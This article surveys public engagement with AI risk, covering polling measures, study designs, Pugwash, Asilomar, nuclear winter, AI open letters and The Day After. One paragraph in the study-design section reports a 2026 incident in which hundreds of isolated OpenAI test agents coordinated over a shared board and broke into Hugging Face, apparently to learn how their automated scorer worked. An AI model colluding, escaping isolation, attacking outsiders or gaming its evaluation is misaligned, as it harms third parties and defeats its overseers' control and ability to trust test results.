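# Public engagement with AI risk beyond expert circles: films, books, art, scientists' forums and citizens' deliberation

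## What public engagement with AI risk means and how its effects are measured

Public engagement with AI risk is any organised attempt to inform, move or consult non-specialists about the harms that artificial intelligence (AI) may cause. It includes feature films and documentaries, novels and popular books, artworks, open letters by scientists, public lectures, and panels of citizens who hear evidence and give a judgement. Scientists and campaigners had already used most of these forms to engage the public on nuclear weapons, genetic engineering and climate change, and much of what researchers know about their effects comes from those cases.

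AI risk is a broad term. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) groups the harms under malicious use (crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons), malfunctions (from unreliability to a loss of human control over AI systems) and systemic risks (disruption of the labour market, weaker human autonomy). Existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and severe loss of human control over the future, is one part of this field, though the best-known warnings have been about it. This breadth makes public concern hard to measure, because a person who tells a pollster that AI worries them may be thinking of their job, their children or human extinction.

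### Who led the discussion, and who wants to widen it

For about a decade, only a small group of people who knew one another discussed the gravest of these risks. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) lists landmarks that show who some of them were. In 2012 the astrophysicist Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. In 2014 the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell published an article on the dangers of AI that drew wide attention. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit with several well-known scientists among its founders and advisers, began work that same spring. An open letter by AI experts and $10 million from Elon Musk followed.

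Outsiders had few ways to join the discussion of AI risk. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) described much of the writing as informal or non-technical and reported no known technical research agenda that discussed existential risk from AI at length. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) noted that the field still had no independent conference, only workshops and panels at larger AI meetings. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises an ethnographic study of the community by Ahmed and colleagues (2024), which found close-knit networks, a shared jargon, heavy reliance on reputation, and a large influence on policy for so small a group. Lay people also had little to react to until November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and millions of people could try it for themselves.

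The public had stories about AI throughout these years, including the *Terminator* films, which began in 1984, but most people took no part in the discussion of AI risk. Since about 2023, several kinds of organisation have tried to involve them, or at least to get their attention.

Organisations that engage the public on AI risk have different aims. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, meant its 2023 statement on extinction risk as a warning, as did the Future of Life Institute with its open letter calling for a pause in AI development. The Seismic Foundation wants to mobilise the public: Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that without large-scale public pressure American policy will favour the technology companies. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, was trying both to inform and to consult the public well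 before 2023. Its *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018), an account of four expert workshops, describes the Society's public lecture series on AI and the dialogues of 2016 and 2017, in which AI researchers met demographically representative groups from across the UK. It also mentions citizens' juries on automated decisions at the RSA, a British charity. Google's AI laboratory DeepMind supported both the lectures and the juries, so some of the money for widening the discussion comes from the industry.

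People who want to warn the public about AI risk will count a rise in worry as success, but a body that wants to consult the public will see the same rise as neither good nor bad. It needs to know who took part, what they learned and whether anyone took notice of their judgement.

### Telling people more, or listening to them

Many attempts to inform or warn rest on what scholars of science communication call the deficit model: the view that the public disagrees with experts because it lacks information, so that telling people more is the remedy. There is a reasonable argument for it. Technical subjects are hard, and people do sometimes change their minds when they learn how a thing works. The fertility scientist Lord Winston made a version of the case in the House of Lords in February 2001, as Hansard (2001), the official record of Parliament, has it. Members of both Houses had faced a flood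 of objections to stem-cell research before the vote, and afterwards, he said, not one letter came. He concluded that objections shrink once somebody explains the issues clearly. (Silence after a lost vote is weak evidence for this. The objectors may simply have given up.)

A similar argument exists for AI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts and found that those least familiar with the ideas of AI safety research were also the least concerned about catastrophe, which the paper treats as a gap in "safety literacy". This is a correlation, and the causation could run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. The deficit model is also an awkward fit for two other reasons. Winston expected information to calm people about stem cells, whereas those who warn about AI expect it to alarm them.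 The model also assumes that experts agree and the public has yet to catch up, but the survey was designed to explain why prominent AI researchers disagree so sharply.

The dialogue model, which critics proposed as an alternative to the deficit model, holds that experts should listen to the public as well as inform it, because lay people raise questions that experts have left out. It became official doctrine in Britain through *Science and Society*, a 2000 report by the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee. The report followed public disputes over genetically modified (GM) food, the cattle disease BSE, and Shell's plan to sink the Brent Spar oil-storage platform in the Atlantic, as Lord Jenkin, who chaired the inquiry, recalled at a debate (summarised in Foundation for Science and Technology, 2000). The committee found a "crisis of trust" but also a healthy public appetite for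 popular science, which is evidence against the idea that people were simply uninterested or ignorant.

It mainly argued that experts often misread what the public objects to. They treat a dispute as a scientific one, and when people object to having their other concerns ruled out, the experts mistake this for hostility to science. For example, participants in the Royal Society's workshop recalled that GM crops became a focus for worries about corporate control and who would benefit. Food safety data doesn't answer the question of who owns the seed, so a campaign that supplies more of it will seem evasive to anyone who asked that question.

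Times Higher Education greeted the Lords report as the end of the deficit model. Two decades later UKRI, Britain's public research funder, wrote in *Science and society 20 years on* that the report was widely credited with a shift towards engagement and deliberation. At the same anniversary, however, experts complained to Research Professional News, in *Twenty years after influential Lords report*, that its recommendations were still being ignored. The dialogue model also has weaknesses. A citizens' panel seats perhaps a hundred people, far fewer than the millions a film can reach. Its supporters also disagree on how far it goes. Jenkin told the Lords of an internet conference with nearly 500 participants that split into two "tribes", one of which saw scientists as pathfinders for society while the other wanted society to have more control over scientists. In 2000, the idea that listening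 restores trust was still a proposal, not a measured result.

### What counts as a result

A claim that a film or campaign "worked" can mean any of seven things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

| Measure | What it records | Where the figures usually come from |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | How many people saw, read or attended something, whatever it did to them | Ticket sales, ratings, view counts |
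| Knowledge | What people can correctly say about AI and its risks | Quiz questions in surveys |
| Concern | How worried people say they are when asked | Survey questions about worry |
| Salience | How readily the issue comes to mind, and how high it ranks against other issues | Open questions about important problems; rankings |
| Support for a policy | Whether people favour a given law or measure | Survey questions about that measure |
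| Action | What people do, such as signing, writing to a representative or giving money | Counts of signatures, letters and donations |
| Breadth | How far participants differ from specialists and from each other in background and opinion | Participants' details, set against the population's |

Reach, concern and salience can change independently. In the figures on AI that Trippenbach and colleagues collected, reach rose a great deal while concern held steady and salience remained low. Warnings of catastrophe have had enormous coverage since ChatGPT appeared, but the share of people who say in various polls that a loss of control over AI concerns them has stayed at around 60%. When the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025, AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. Internet searches for "AI extinction"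 stayed extremely low through the open letters and the 2023 summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, and searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when news stories linked chatbots to suicides.

The gap between concern and salience matters because respondents can easily say "yes, that worries me". Trippenbach and colleagues cite political scientists who find that elites and institutions largely decide policy on low-salience issues, with little influence from popular demand. Their foundation has a stake in the argument because it wants campaigns to move away from talk of extinction. Search counts are also a crude measure, since someone can worry a great deal about AI without ever typing "AI extinction". But the ranking and the search counts agree, and neither depends on how the pollster worded a question about worry.

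### How a story might change a belief

People judge how probable an event is by how easily an example comes to mind, so a vivid picture of one can make it seem more likely. Psychologists call this the availability heuristic. Trippenbach and colleagues apply it to Adam Raine, a teenager whose suicide after conversations with a chatbot led to a lawsuit and heavy coverage in 2025. People who have read about him may come to think such deaths are more common than they are. A film could also make an invented catastrophe seem more likely, though viewers know it is invented and may discount it.

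A story can also influence beliefs by absorbing its audience. People deep in a story have little attention left for arguing with it, so they may accept a belief the plot takes for granted, even if they would object to it in a lecture. However, it is mostly human drama that absorbs people. According to the Royal Society's account, screen stories need bodies and conflict, and viewers identify with the robots in the series *Westworld* because they are watching human actors show human feelings. A viewer may well gain sympathy for robots without forming an opinion about the control of software.

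Repeated exposure could influence people who never thought much about any one story. A claim they have heard many times feels familiar, and people tend to take familiarity as a sign of truth. AI fiction is repetitive because studios prefer to finance films that resemble earlier successes. British news outlets also often illustrate articles on AI safety with the Terminator. If beliefs about AI formed this way over forty years, a survey around a single new film will miss nearly all of the effect, because the people who skip that film have seen the others.

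People who never watch a film can still learn about it from news coverage, such as reviews or a politician's answer to a question about it, or from a colleague who saw it. For example, *The Day After*, the 1983 American television film about nuclear war, became a news event. Research on elections since the 1940s, which Trippenbach and colleagues review, gives some reason to think that conversations with people who saw a film matter, because it found that personal contact with opinion leaders in their own communities was the main influence on how voters decided.

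Trust in the messenger affects whether public engagement with AI risk has an effect. Climate scientists and others at the Royal Society's workshops thought, from experience rather than measured effects, that the public's trust in scientists shapes how it receives a new technology. Trust is a delicate matter for AI because some of the loudest warnings come from the companies that build it. In the Seismic Foundation's survey, 42% of respondents thought that AI developers do not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% thought that they do. Some listeners could take a warning from the head of such a company as candid, while others could take the same warning as advertising.

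A story can also have the opposite of the effect the storyteller intended. Trippenbach and colleagues draw on terror management theory, which holds that people defend themselves against reminders of their own death by playing down or avoiding the message. They infer that talk of extinction will put most people off. The research behind the theory mostly concerns other subjects, such as cancer care, so their inference about AI is a hypothesis that still needs to be tested in experiments.

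### What the study designs rule out

Suppose 66% of the people who watched a film about a runaway AI say the next day that AI worries them. This figure doesn't show whether the film affected them, because people who are already worried are more likely to choose such a film, a distortion called self-selection. A before-and-after study deals with part of this problem by asking people the same questions before and after the film, so that their existing worry isn't counted as an effect of the film. But other events between the two surveys could also change their answers, so researchers also need a comparison group of people who did not watch the film.

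Take some invented numbers. Before the broadcast 60% of the future viewers are worried about AI, and afterwards 66%. Among non-viewers the share goes from 50% to 55%. A report that looked only at viewers would announce a rise of six points. But non-viewers rose by five without seeing a minute of the film, and the difference between the two changes is

(66 − 60) − (55 − 50) = 1 point.

If viewers would otherwise have changed as much as non-viewers did, at most one point can be attributed to watching the film. The true figure may be lower, because people who choose a film about AI probably also follow news about AI more closely. Chance could also produce a difference of this size, since the margin of error is nearly nine points either way with 500 people in each group and a new sample for each survey. The ten-point gap before the broadcast is due to self-selection, so it is not evidence of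 the film's effect.

The five points that both groups share are harder to explain. If they came from news coverage of the film, the film influenced far more people than those who watched it, and the comparison misses most of its effect. But an unrelated event in the same week could also have produced them, with almost no contribution from the film. Researchers cannot tell which from the survey alone, so they have to look at what the news was about.

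The kind of event that could upset such a comparison occurred in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was running in a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a shared board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, not to steal answers. Staff of METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, carried out the investigation at OpenAI's offices. They looked mostly at 7 to 13 July and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging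 Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI did not know of the attack while it was happening.

A survey experiment avoids the problems of self-selection and outside events. Researchers randomly assign people to different texts or clips, or to none, so differences in their answers come from the material. But the situation is rather artificial. Participants spend a few minutes on the material because the researchers asked them to, and answer at once, without discussing it with friends or seeing newspaper coverage. The results are therefore weak evidence of any effect a month later. In some tests of messages, people only pick the most and least compelling statements from a set. This ranks the statements against each other but does not measure whether any of them changed people's minds.

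The usual design for citizens' panels is the deliberative poll. Organisers choose a mini-public, a small group selected by lot to resemble a population, which hears evidence and discusses it over a weekend. The members fill in the same questionnaire before and after, usually alongside a control group that does not deliberate. Selection by lot keeps the organisers from inviting only enthusiasts, and the control group lets researchers account for outside events. But people can still refuse the invitation, and those who accept may be unusually interested or have more free time. The design also measures only the combined effect of the weekend, so researchers cannot tell whether the briefing papers, the experts or the other participants changed somebody's mind.

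Other kinds of study do not measure an audience's beliefs before and after. Archival historians can establish who said what to whom, and in what order, so they can rule out the claim that a film prompted a decision made before its release. They can seldom show that a later decision would not have been made without the film. Content analysis, in which researchers code what films or articles portray, describes what audiences were offered but not what they took from it. Case reports by film-makers and campaigners tend to be good on reach and weak on any effects that followed. Repeated opinion polls cover the whole population, including people who never saw a film or attended a panel. They can show that concern rose in a given month, but not whether a film, a hacking incident or a wave of redundancies in that month caused the rise.

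## What the historical record shows about scientists' forums, from the atomic bomb to AI

Scientists have organised to warn about their own inventions since 1945. Hardly anyone surveyed the public before and after their meetings and appeals, so most of the evidence about their effects comes from historians. Some forums met in private and tried to influence governments, while others took their warnings to newspapers and television, and AI researchers have since tried both approaches.

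### How historians trace influence

To find out whether a meeting changed a policy, historians trace who first wrote an idea down, who brought it to the meeting, who heard it there, whether a listener later put it to a minister, and whether it appears in the treaty. Letters and minutes supply the dates, government files show what officials already thought, and memoirs suggest motives. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista used this method for *Unarmed Forces* (1999), still the main book on Pugwash, a series of private conferences on nuclear weapons that began in 1957. *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019) lists the Moscow archives he was able to use, which belonged to the Academy of Sciences, the Communist Party's Central Committee and the Foreign Ministry.

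One of his most useful finds there was a 1972 report by Mikhail Millionshchikov, the head of the Soviet Pugwash group. Millionshchikov wrote that Pugwash proposals had contributed to six arms agreements, but he was also trying to persuade his government to keep supporting the group, so he had a strong incentive to overstate Pugwash's influence.

Politicians' recollections have a similar problem. Karnofsky (2019), in *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*, repeats Mikhail Gorbachev's remark to Joseph Rotblat, Pugwash's long-serving secretary general, that Pugwash scientists had been crucial in shaping his views against nuclear weapons. But in an interview in 2000, Gorbachev also called scientists' models of a "nuclear winter" a great stimulus. Both accounts may be true, but a historian can't tell from them how much each influence mattered.

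Even with complete records, historians cannot observe how the Cold War would have gone without Pugwash. They rely on partial comparisons, such as looking at proposals that the same forum pushed without success, or at other ways officials could have heard the same argument. They also tend to study the treaties that governments signed, which makes any forum look more effective than it was.

### Pugwash and the case for privacy

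Pugwash grew out of a public appeal. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test, Castle Bravo, went wrong and showered a Japanese fishing boat with radioactive fallout, and one of the crew died. The accident made news around the world. That December the philosopher Bertrand Russell spoke about nuclear war in a BBC radio talk called "Man's Peril". According to McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest*, he thought the next step should be an authoritative statement by scientists.

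Russell presented that statement in London on 9 July 1955. It had eleven signatories, nine of them Nobel laureates, including Albert Einstein, who had died in April. Russell and Einstein (1955), in *Russell-Einstein Manifesto*, called on scientists to "assemble in conference" to appraise the danger. The press covered it widely, and Rotblat, the most junior signatory, later recalled that it had struck a chord with the public. That is a participant's memory of reach, and the scientists had no way to measure anything more. (Even simple facts about the day are slippery. Kraft and Sachse (2020), in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, place the event at the Guildhall, but Pugwash's *London Launch of the Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955) lists a recording of the press conference at Caxton Hall.)

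The conference took place two years later, when 22 scientists from ten countries met at the estate of the businessman Cyrus Eaton in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. They aimed to influence governments, keep scientists in touch across the Cold War divide, and educate the public. On the third aim, *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018) reports that a small committee chose all the participants, who talked in private and then published a statement of their findings. The organisation sent its proceedings and newsletter to about 850 readers, including heads of state.

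Discussions ran under the Chatham House rule, by which nobody may reveal who said what, so that a Soviet physicist could try out an idea his government had not approved. Western members also had to avoid looking like a Soviet front, and publicity made that harder. The committee broke with Eaton, who liked to make public pronouncements about cooperation with Moscow. By the early 1960s it also found Russell, the physicist Leo Szilard and the chemist Linus Pauling troublesome, each for different reasons, and two of the three were among the best-known public campaigners against the bomb.

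Pugwash reached officials more effectively than its founders could have expected. From about 1960, the American and British governments began to see it as a useful channel to Moscow, and people close to government, such as Henry Kissinger and the British scientific adviser Solly Zuckerman, started to attend. The Soviet state chose its own participants and questioned them when they came home. This control limited what they could say but also gave them access that Western dissenters lacked. Evangelista calls this the "paradox of state strength".

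Pugwash barely reached the public. About 430 scientists had attended one of its conferences by 1967. The historian Lodovica Clavarino writes that few citizens, or even scholars, had heard of it before it shared the Nobel Peace Prize with Rotblat in 1995, partly because its members often avoided publicity.

### Did Pugwash change any treaties?

Admirers of the Pugwash conferences usually credit them with helping to bring about two treaties. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 ended American, Soviet and British nuclear tests except those underground, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted American and Soviet defences against each other's missiles. Karnofsky, who reviewed the history for a charitable funder, found the case for this influence fairly strong because people closely involved in both negotiations had credited Pugwash directly.

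*Unarmed Forces* follows the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's thinking on the test ban through to the signing of the treaty. Physics Today's review of the book praises its detail and the power of its argument. But there was plenty of other pressure for a ban. Norman Cousins, an American magazine editor, carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev from October 1962 to August 1963. Pauling had started a petition against testing in 1957. The Arms Control Association's *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too* reports that 2,000 American scientists supported it within two weeks and 11,000 scientists worldwide within months, although it includes Einstein, who had died two years earlier. With so many efforts under way at once, we don't know how much private conferences contributed.

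The ABM Treaty is a better test because the idea behind it, banning a defence, was unusual enough to trace. American scientists reasoned that if one country builds a shield, its rival's cheapest response is to build enough extra missiles to overwhelm it. A shield also favours whoever fires first in a crisis, since it then has to stop only what remains of the other side's arsenal. Evangelista and colleagues note that the Soviet participants at Pugwash did not accept this logic at first, and the Americans worked hard to persuade them.

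There is good evidence that they succeeded. The head of the Soviet delegation was sceptical in January 1964 but more sympathetic later that year, after further informal meetings. Two Americans who had met him before and after those meetings noticed the difference. At a conference in 1967, a leading Soviet scientist argued for limits on missile defence while a Soviet military official argued against them. Their disagreement caught the attention of political leaders in Moscow.

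Soviet scientists could reach Leonid Brezhnev and his colleagues, but there is very little direct evidence that they used this access to argue against missile defences. The Soviet government later justified its position with the scientists' arguments, which Evangelista takes as a sign that the scientists had influence. The government may also have adopted American reasoning because it was negotiating with Americans.

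Sceptics can explain the treaty without Pugwash. Soviet leaders badly wanted an arms agreement of some kind, and they could have heard the same argument from American officials. If they had already concluded that their defences would never work, they lost almost nothing by giving them up. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, a case study that accepts much of Evangelista's account, concludes that the talks, if they had any effect, may have been necessary for Soviet negotiators to propose extensive limits, but were not necessary for the treaty itself.

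Kraft and colleagues think that Pugwash arguably changed the climate of opinion in which governments made policy, and that it may have influenced policy directly. Better evidence may never turn up, because members preferred to settle sensitive business face to face or by telephone, and many government files remain secret. The conferences were also private, which made them useful to officials, but Rubinson (2019), in *Pugwash literature review*, counts this privacy among the main obstacles to research on them.

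Pugwash itself allows a partial comparison. Its Japanese scientists wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, as did much of the Japanese public, while the American and Soviet delegates of the 1960s took deterrence for granted. The superpowers later signed agreements compatible with deterrence and never came close to abolition. This suggests that a closed forum can help governments move towards a measure they already partly want, but it is much weaker evidence that such a forum can change what they want.

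### Taking the warning to the public

Other scientists had gone to the public from the start. Veterans of the atomic bomb project founded the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in Chicago in 1945. In 1947 they put a clock on its cover, set at a few minutes to midnight, to show how close they thought the world was to catastrophe. Eugene Rabinowitch, its editor for many years, treated public warnings and private talks as parts of the same job. He also sat on Pugwash's ruling committee and reported on its conferences in the magazine.

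The Doomsday Clock reaches people because it fits in a newspaper headline. It stood at four minutes to midnight in November 1983 and at two minutes in 2018, according to Physics World's *The Day After 35 years later*. Experts set the clock by judgement, although it looks like a measurement, and they are slow to change it. They did not move it during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962.

Physicians had a different advantage because they could describe nuclear war as a medical problem. In 1962 a group of Boston doctors published a series of articles on what hydrogen bombs would do to their city, including how few doctors would survive to treat the burned. In 1980 the American cardiologist Bernard Lown and his Soviet colleague Yevgeny Chazov founded International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War. Chazov treated the Soviet leadership, so the group had the kind of access that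 Pugwash had cultivated. It also reached the public in 1982, when Soviet television broadcast an hour of American and Soviet doctors discussing nuclear war. Three years later the group won the Nobel Peace Prize. Scholars find it harder to say what the viewers thought, since nobody outside the Soviet state could easily have asked them.

The sharpest dispute about going public came in 1983. Five scientists, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, had calculated that smoke from burning cities could block enough sunlight to cause a "nuclear winter", with freezing temperatures and failed harvests far from any explosion. Sagan announced the finding on 30 October in *Parade*, a magazine that came with Sunday newspapers across the United States, and a large conference in Washington opened the next day. The technical paper did not appear in *Science* until 23 December.

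Critics objected that millions of people had heard the conclusion nearly two months before most scientists could check the working. Sagan's group answered, reasonably, that they had shown their results to a large meeting of scientists that spring and that a threat to civilisation should not have to wait for journal publication. But the objection gained force in 1986, when two climate scientists reported that better models gave much milder cooling, soon called a "nuclear autumn". Because the public had already heard the original conclusion, a correction that would have been routine in a journal looked like a retreat. Later modelling has revived the concern about nuclear winter.

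Lawrence Badash's *A Nuclear Winter's Tale* (2009) tells this story and covers the official response. Sagan argued that the risk of nuclear winter called for deep cuts in nuclear arsenals. The Defense Department replied that its arms build-up would prevent nuclear war, and therefore nuclear winter. Both accepted, at least for argument's sake, that the danger was real, but they drew opposite conclusions. Scientists can use a forum to persuade the public that something is dangerous and still lose the argument about what to do.

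The effect on the public is also hard to isolate. The television film *The Day After* came out three weeks after Sagan's article, and Sagan joined the panel discussion that followed it. Any increase in public worry about nuclear war that December could have come from the article or the film.

### Asilomar, 1975

The most famous scientists' meeting on a dangerous technology was about recombinant DNA. In 1973 biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. The technique raised hopes of cheap medicines such as insulin, but some of the researchers feared that it might also turn ordinary laboratory bacteria into new pathogens.

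Several scientists wrote to the National Academy of Sciences, which asked the biochemist Paul Berg to form a group. In July 1974, the group called for a voluntary halt to the experiments it considered most hazardous, a response that Russo calls remarkably swift in *Reconsidering Asilomar*. Researchers generally kept to the moratorium, though nobody could have forced them to. According to Katja Grace's case study, the conference that followed was meant to decide what to do about the moratorium and to draw up safety rules for the work.

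The Asilomar conference opened on 24 February 1975 on the Californian coast. Cobb (2025), in *Money and murder*, counts about 150 people, mostly American scientists, with some company and government representatives and 16 journalists. According to GMWatch, a group that campaigns against genetically modified crops, the organisers admitted journalists only after critics complained that the public was excluded. Alexander Capron, one of a few lawyers who attended, told Michigan Public (2025) that although fear of the dangers had prompted the meeting, most participants were "worked up about how exciting it will be to do the work".

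The organisers limited the agenda to laboratory safety, leaving out biological weapons, the ethics of altering human genes, and the question of who would profit. Yet Stanford University had applied for a patent on the technique during the moratorium, and Berg knew of the plan. Genentech, the first company built on recombinant DNA, was founded in 1976.

In WBHM's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain*, Capron recalls that he and the other lawyers bluntly warned the scientists that if they did not take the lead in being careful, people who knew less about the field and cared less about its progress would step in. By the end of the meeting, the participants had agreed to match precautions to risk. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and the most dangerous would have to wait.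 The National Institutes of Health turned the agreement into official guidelines in 1976. Laboratories that wanted its funding had to comply, which gave the agreement a force that few scientists' statements have had.

Critics say that Asilomar kept the public out to keep scientists in charge. According to the encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference*, they argue that scientists pushed social and ethical questions aside to make the new technology legitimate and to persuade people that scientists were best placed to control it. Capron's account partly supports this, since the lawyers had presented self-regulation as a way of keeping outsiders away.

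Defenders reply that the meeting achieved something only because its agenda was narrow. In a few days 150 people could agree on what precautions each laboratory needed, but not on whether anyone should alter human genes. The journalists there reported what they heard, the research went ahead, and the feared epidemics never came. Some scientists complained instead that there had been too much caution. James Watson, who had signed the call for a moratorium, later thought it a mistake because he believed the danger had been imaginary.

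The safety record shows that the guidelines were not too lax. But the critics' main concern was who should own and control the technology, which a safety record can't settle. That question arose again in Europe in the 1990s over genetically modified crops.

Cambridge, Massachusetts, provided one small test of the fear that outsiders would shut the research down. In 1976 its city council halted the riskier recombinant DNA work at Harvard and MIT and set up a review board of residents with no stake in the research. After hearing experts from both sides for several months, the board let the work go ahead with a few precautions beyond the federal ones. This was only one city, and a university city, but lay people who had time to learn about the subject ended up with views fairly close to the scientists'.

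A meeting at Asilomar in February 2025, fifty years after the original, covered some of the subjects missing in 1975. The programme included biological weapons, artificial cells and the use of AI in biology. The historian Luis Campos, one of the organisers, told reporters that the technologies might change but that people's ways of reasoning about what could happen were very familiar. The unease about outsiders was familiar too. GMWatch, a campaign group, reports that journalists had to register with the organisers and identify themselves as press, and it complains about the influence of funders, which the organisers denied. The group was likely to be critical anyway, but critics in 1975 had also asked whose voices counted.

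### Forums on AI

AI researchers have copied all of these models, sometimes down to the venue.

| Forum | Who signed or attended | Part for non-specialists | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar AI Principles, January 2017 | Over 100 invited researchers and others from industry, law, economics and philosophy | They could sign the finished text | California's legislature endorsed the 23 principles in 2018, without binding force |
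| Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk, May 2023 | Several hundred AI researchers and other prominent people, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | None in the drafting | Worldwide coverage; eight days later Britain announced a summit on AI safety |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | AI pioneers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, with politicians, clergy and entertainers | Anyone could sign, and more than 100,000 people did | Wide coverage; no major AI power has enacted the ban it called for |
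| International Dialogues on AI Safety, since October 2023 | Chinese and Western scientists and policy experts, by invitation | None | Joint statements on "red lines" for AI; little public evidence of their effect on governments |

The Future of Life Institute chose Asilomar for its 2017 meeting because of the site's association with the 1975 meeting, but it reproduced only part of the original. The 1975 participants had already stopped some of their own experiments, and a public agency that funded much of the field turned their conclusions into rules. Nobody had stopped any work before the 2017 meeting, and much of the leading research was in private companies that no grant-maker could discipline. Berg had warned about this in *Nature* in 2008, writing that scientists at publicly funded institutions should work with the wider public on regulation as early as possible, because it will be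 too late once company scientists dominate a field.

Employees of AI companies are in an awkward position between the two. In July 2026 they published their own letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which, like the warning from Berg's group, was about work in their own field. But Berg and his colleagues could keep a moratorium by not doing certain experiments, whereas an employee who stops work can be replaced. Any influence the letter had on the companies would show up first in internal messages and minutes, which historians may not see for decades.

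The 2023 statement said in a single sentence that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It named no policy, so people who disagreed about nearly everything else could sign it. Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, had met the heads of the same three companies on 24 May, six days before the statement came out, and the government's account of that meeting mentioned existential threats. The statement therefore can't have introduced him to the idea, though it may have given him political cover or urgency for the British summit at Bletchley Park that November. It did not lead many members of the wider public to look up AI and extinction, as the search figures in the previous section showed.

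The superintelligence statement drew a more politically varied group, including Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. It called for a ban on developing AI far more capable than people until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The statement involved little discussion, because the Future of Life Institute had settled the wording and everyone else could only sign or decline. Unusually, it made public support a condition for going ahead. Neither Pugwash nor the original Asilomar meeting gave the public that kind of say, even on paper.

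The International Dialogues on AI Safety are the closest thing to a new Pugwash. Prominent Chinese and Western computer scientists meet privately and publish what they agree on, and after their Beijing meeting in March 2024 they cited Cold War scientific cooperation as a precedent. Their effects will be as hard to trace as Pugwash's. If Evangelista's paradox also holds for China, the Chinese participants may have easier access to their leaders than the Western participants have to theirs, but less freedom to disagree with them. Kraft and Sachse's volume gives some reason to expect this lack of freedom, since it shows that the Chinese government kept strict control of the scientists it sent to Pugwash.

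### When a forum reaches the public, and when only officials

Closed forums reached officials when their members had connections in government and the government had a use for them. Pugwash had existed for three years before Western governments showed much interest, and they did so more because they needed a channel to Moscow than because its message had changed. The Bletchley summit fits the same pattern, since Sunak had already met the company heads in his office. Public fame was not needed to reach officials and could be a handicap, as Eaton found.

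The warnings that reached the public usually arrived alongside something people could already see or picture. Russell's manifesto followed an accident in which fallout had killed a fisherman, and the warning about nuclear winter came out in the same season as a film about the bombing of Kansas City. Scientists also needed somebody like Sagan, who was willing to write for a Sunday magazine and put up with his colleagues' disapproval. A statement on its own can get a day or two of headlines, but nobody carefully measured whether any of these warnings changed what people believed.

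Reaching the public is also different from including it. Most of the scientists who went to the newspapers were no more interested in lay people's own questions than those who met in private. In this history, only the Cambridge review board had lay members who heard the evidence, argued about it and gave a judgement that counted. A city council set up the board, over the objections of many scientists.

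## Before-and-after surveys of films about nuclear war and climate change

Researchers have surveyed the public before and after several films, which they have not done for the scientists' appeals. The American television network ABC announced *The Day After*, a drama about nuclear war, months before it broadcast the film on 20 November 1983, so social scientists had time to prepare questionnaires, and they carried out dozens of studies. Since then, a smaller group of researchers has studied the audiences of films about climate change.

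### The film and the fuss around it

*The Day After* follows people in and around Lawrence, Kansas, and Kansas City, a region with many missile silos. A farming family plans a daughter's wedding while the news reports a worsening crisis in Germany. The missiles land, and the rest of the film shows survivors dying of radiation sickness while the government can do little for them. Officials tell farmers to scrape the poisoned topsoil off their fields and start planting again. In the last scene, a dying doctor weeps in the ruins of his house.

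ABC described the film as apolitical. Overpeck's (2012) history of its production and reception, *'Remember! it's Only a Movie!'*, gives some reasons to doubt this. Most of the screenwriter's listed sources were books and reports by opponents of nuclear weapons. The director, Nicholas Meyer, told journalists that ABC was paying to "call Ronald Reagan a liar", because members of Reagan's administration had said that Americans could survive a nuclear war. But the film-makers cut a reference to American missiles in Europe, and no character argues for any policy.

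Both sides of the nuclear debate drew attention to the film. Campaigners for a "freeze", an agreement by both superpowers to stop adding to their nuclear arsenals, obtained advance copies and organised viewing parties. Members of Physicians for Social Responsibility, an anti-nuclear group, appeared on more than 150 television programmes around the time of the broadcast. Conservatives unintentionally publicised the film by denouncing it as propaganda, before most of them had seen it. Psychiatrists advised people not to watch alone. Forecasts of the audience had ranged from 30 to 80 million, and Overpeck thinks the controversy helped to push the total higher.

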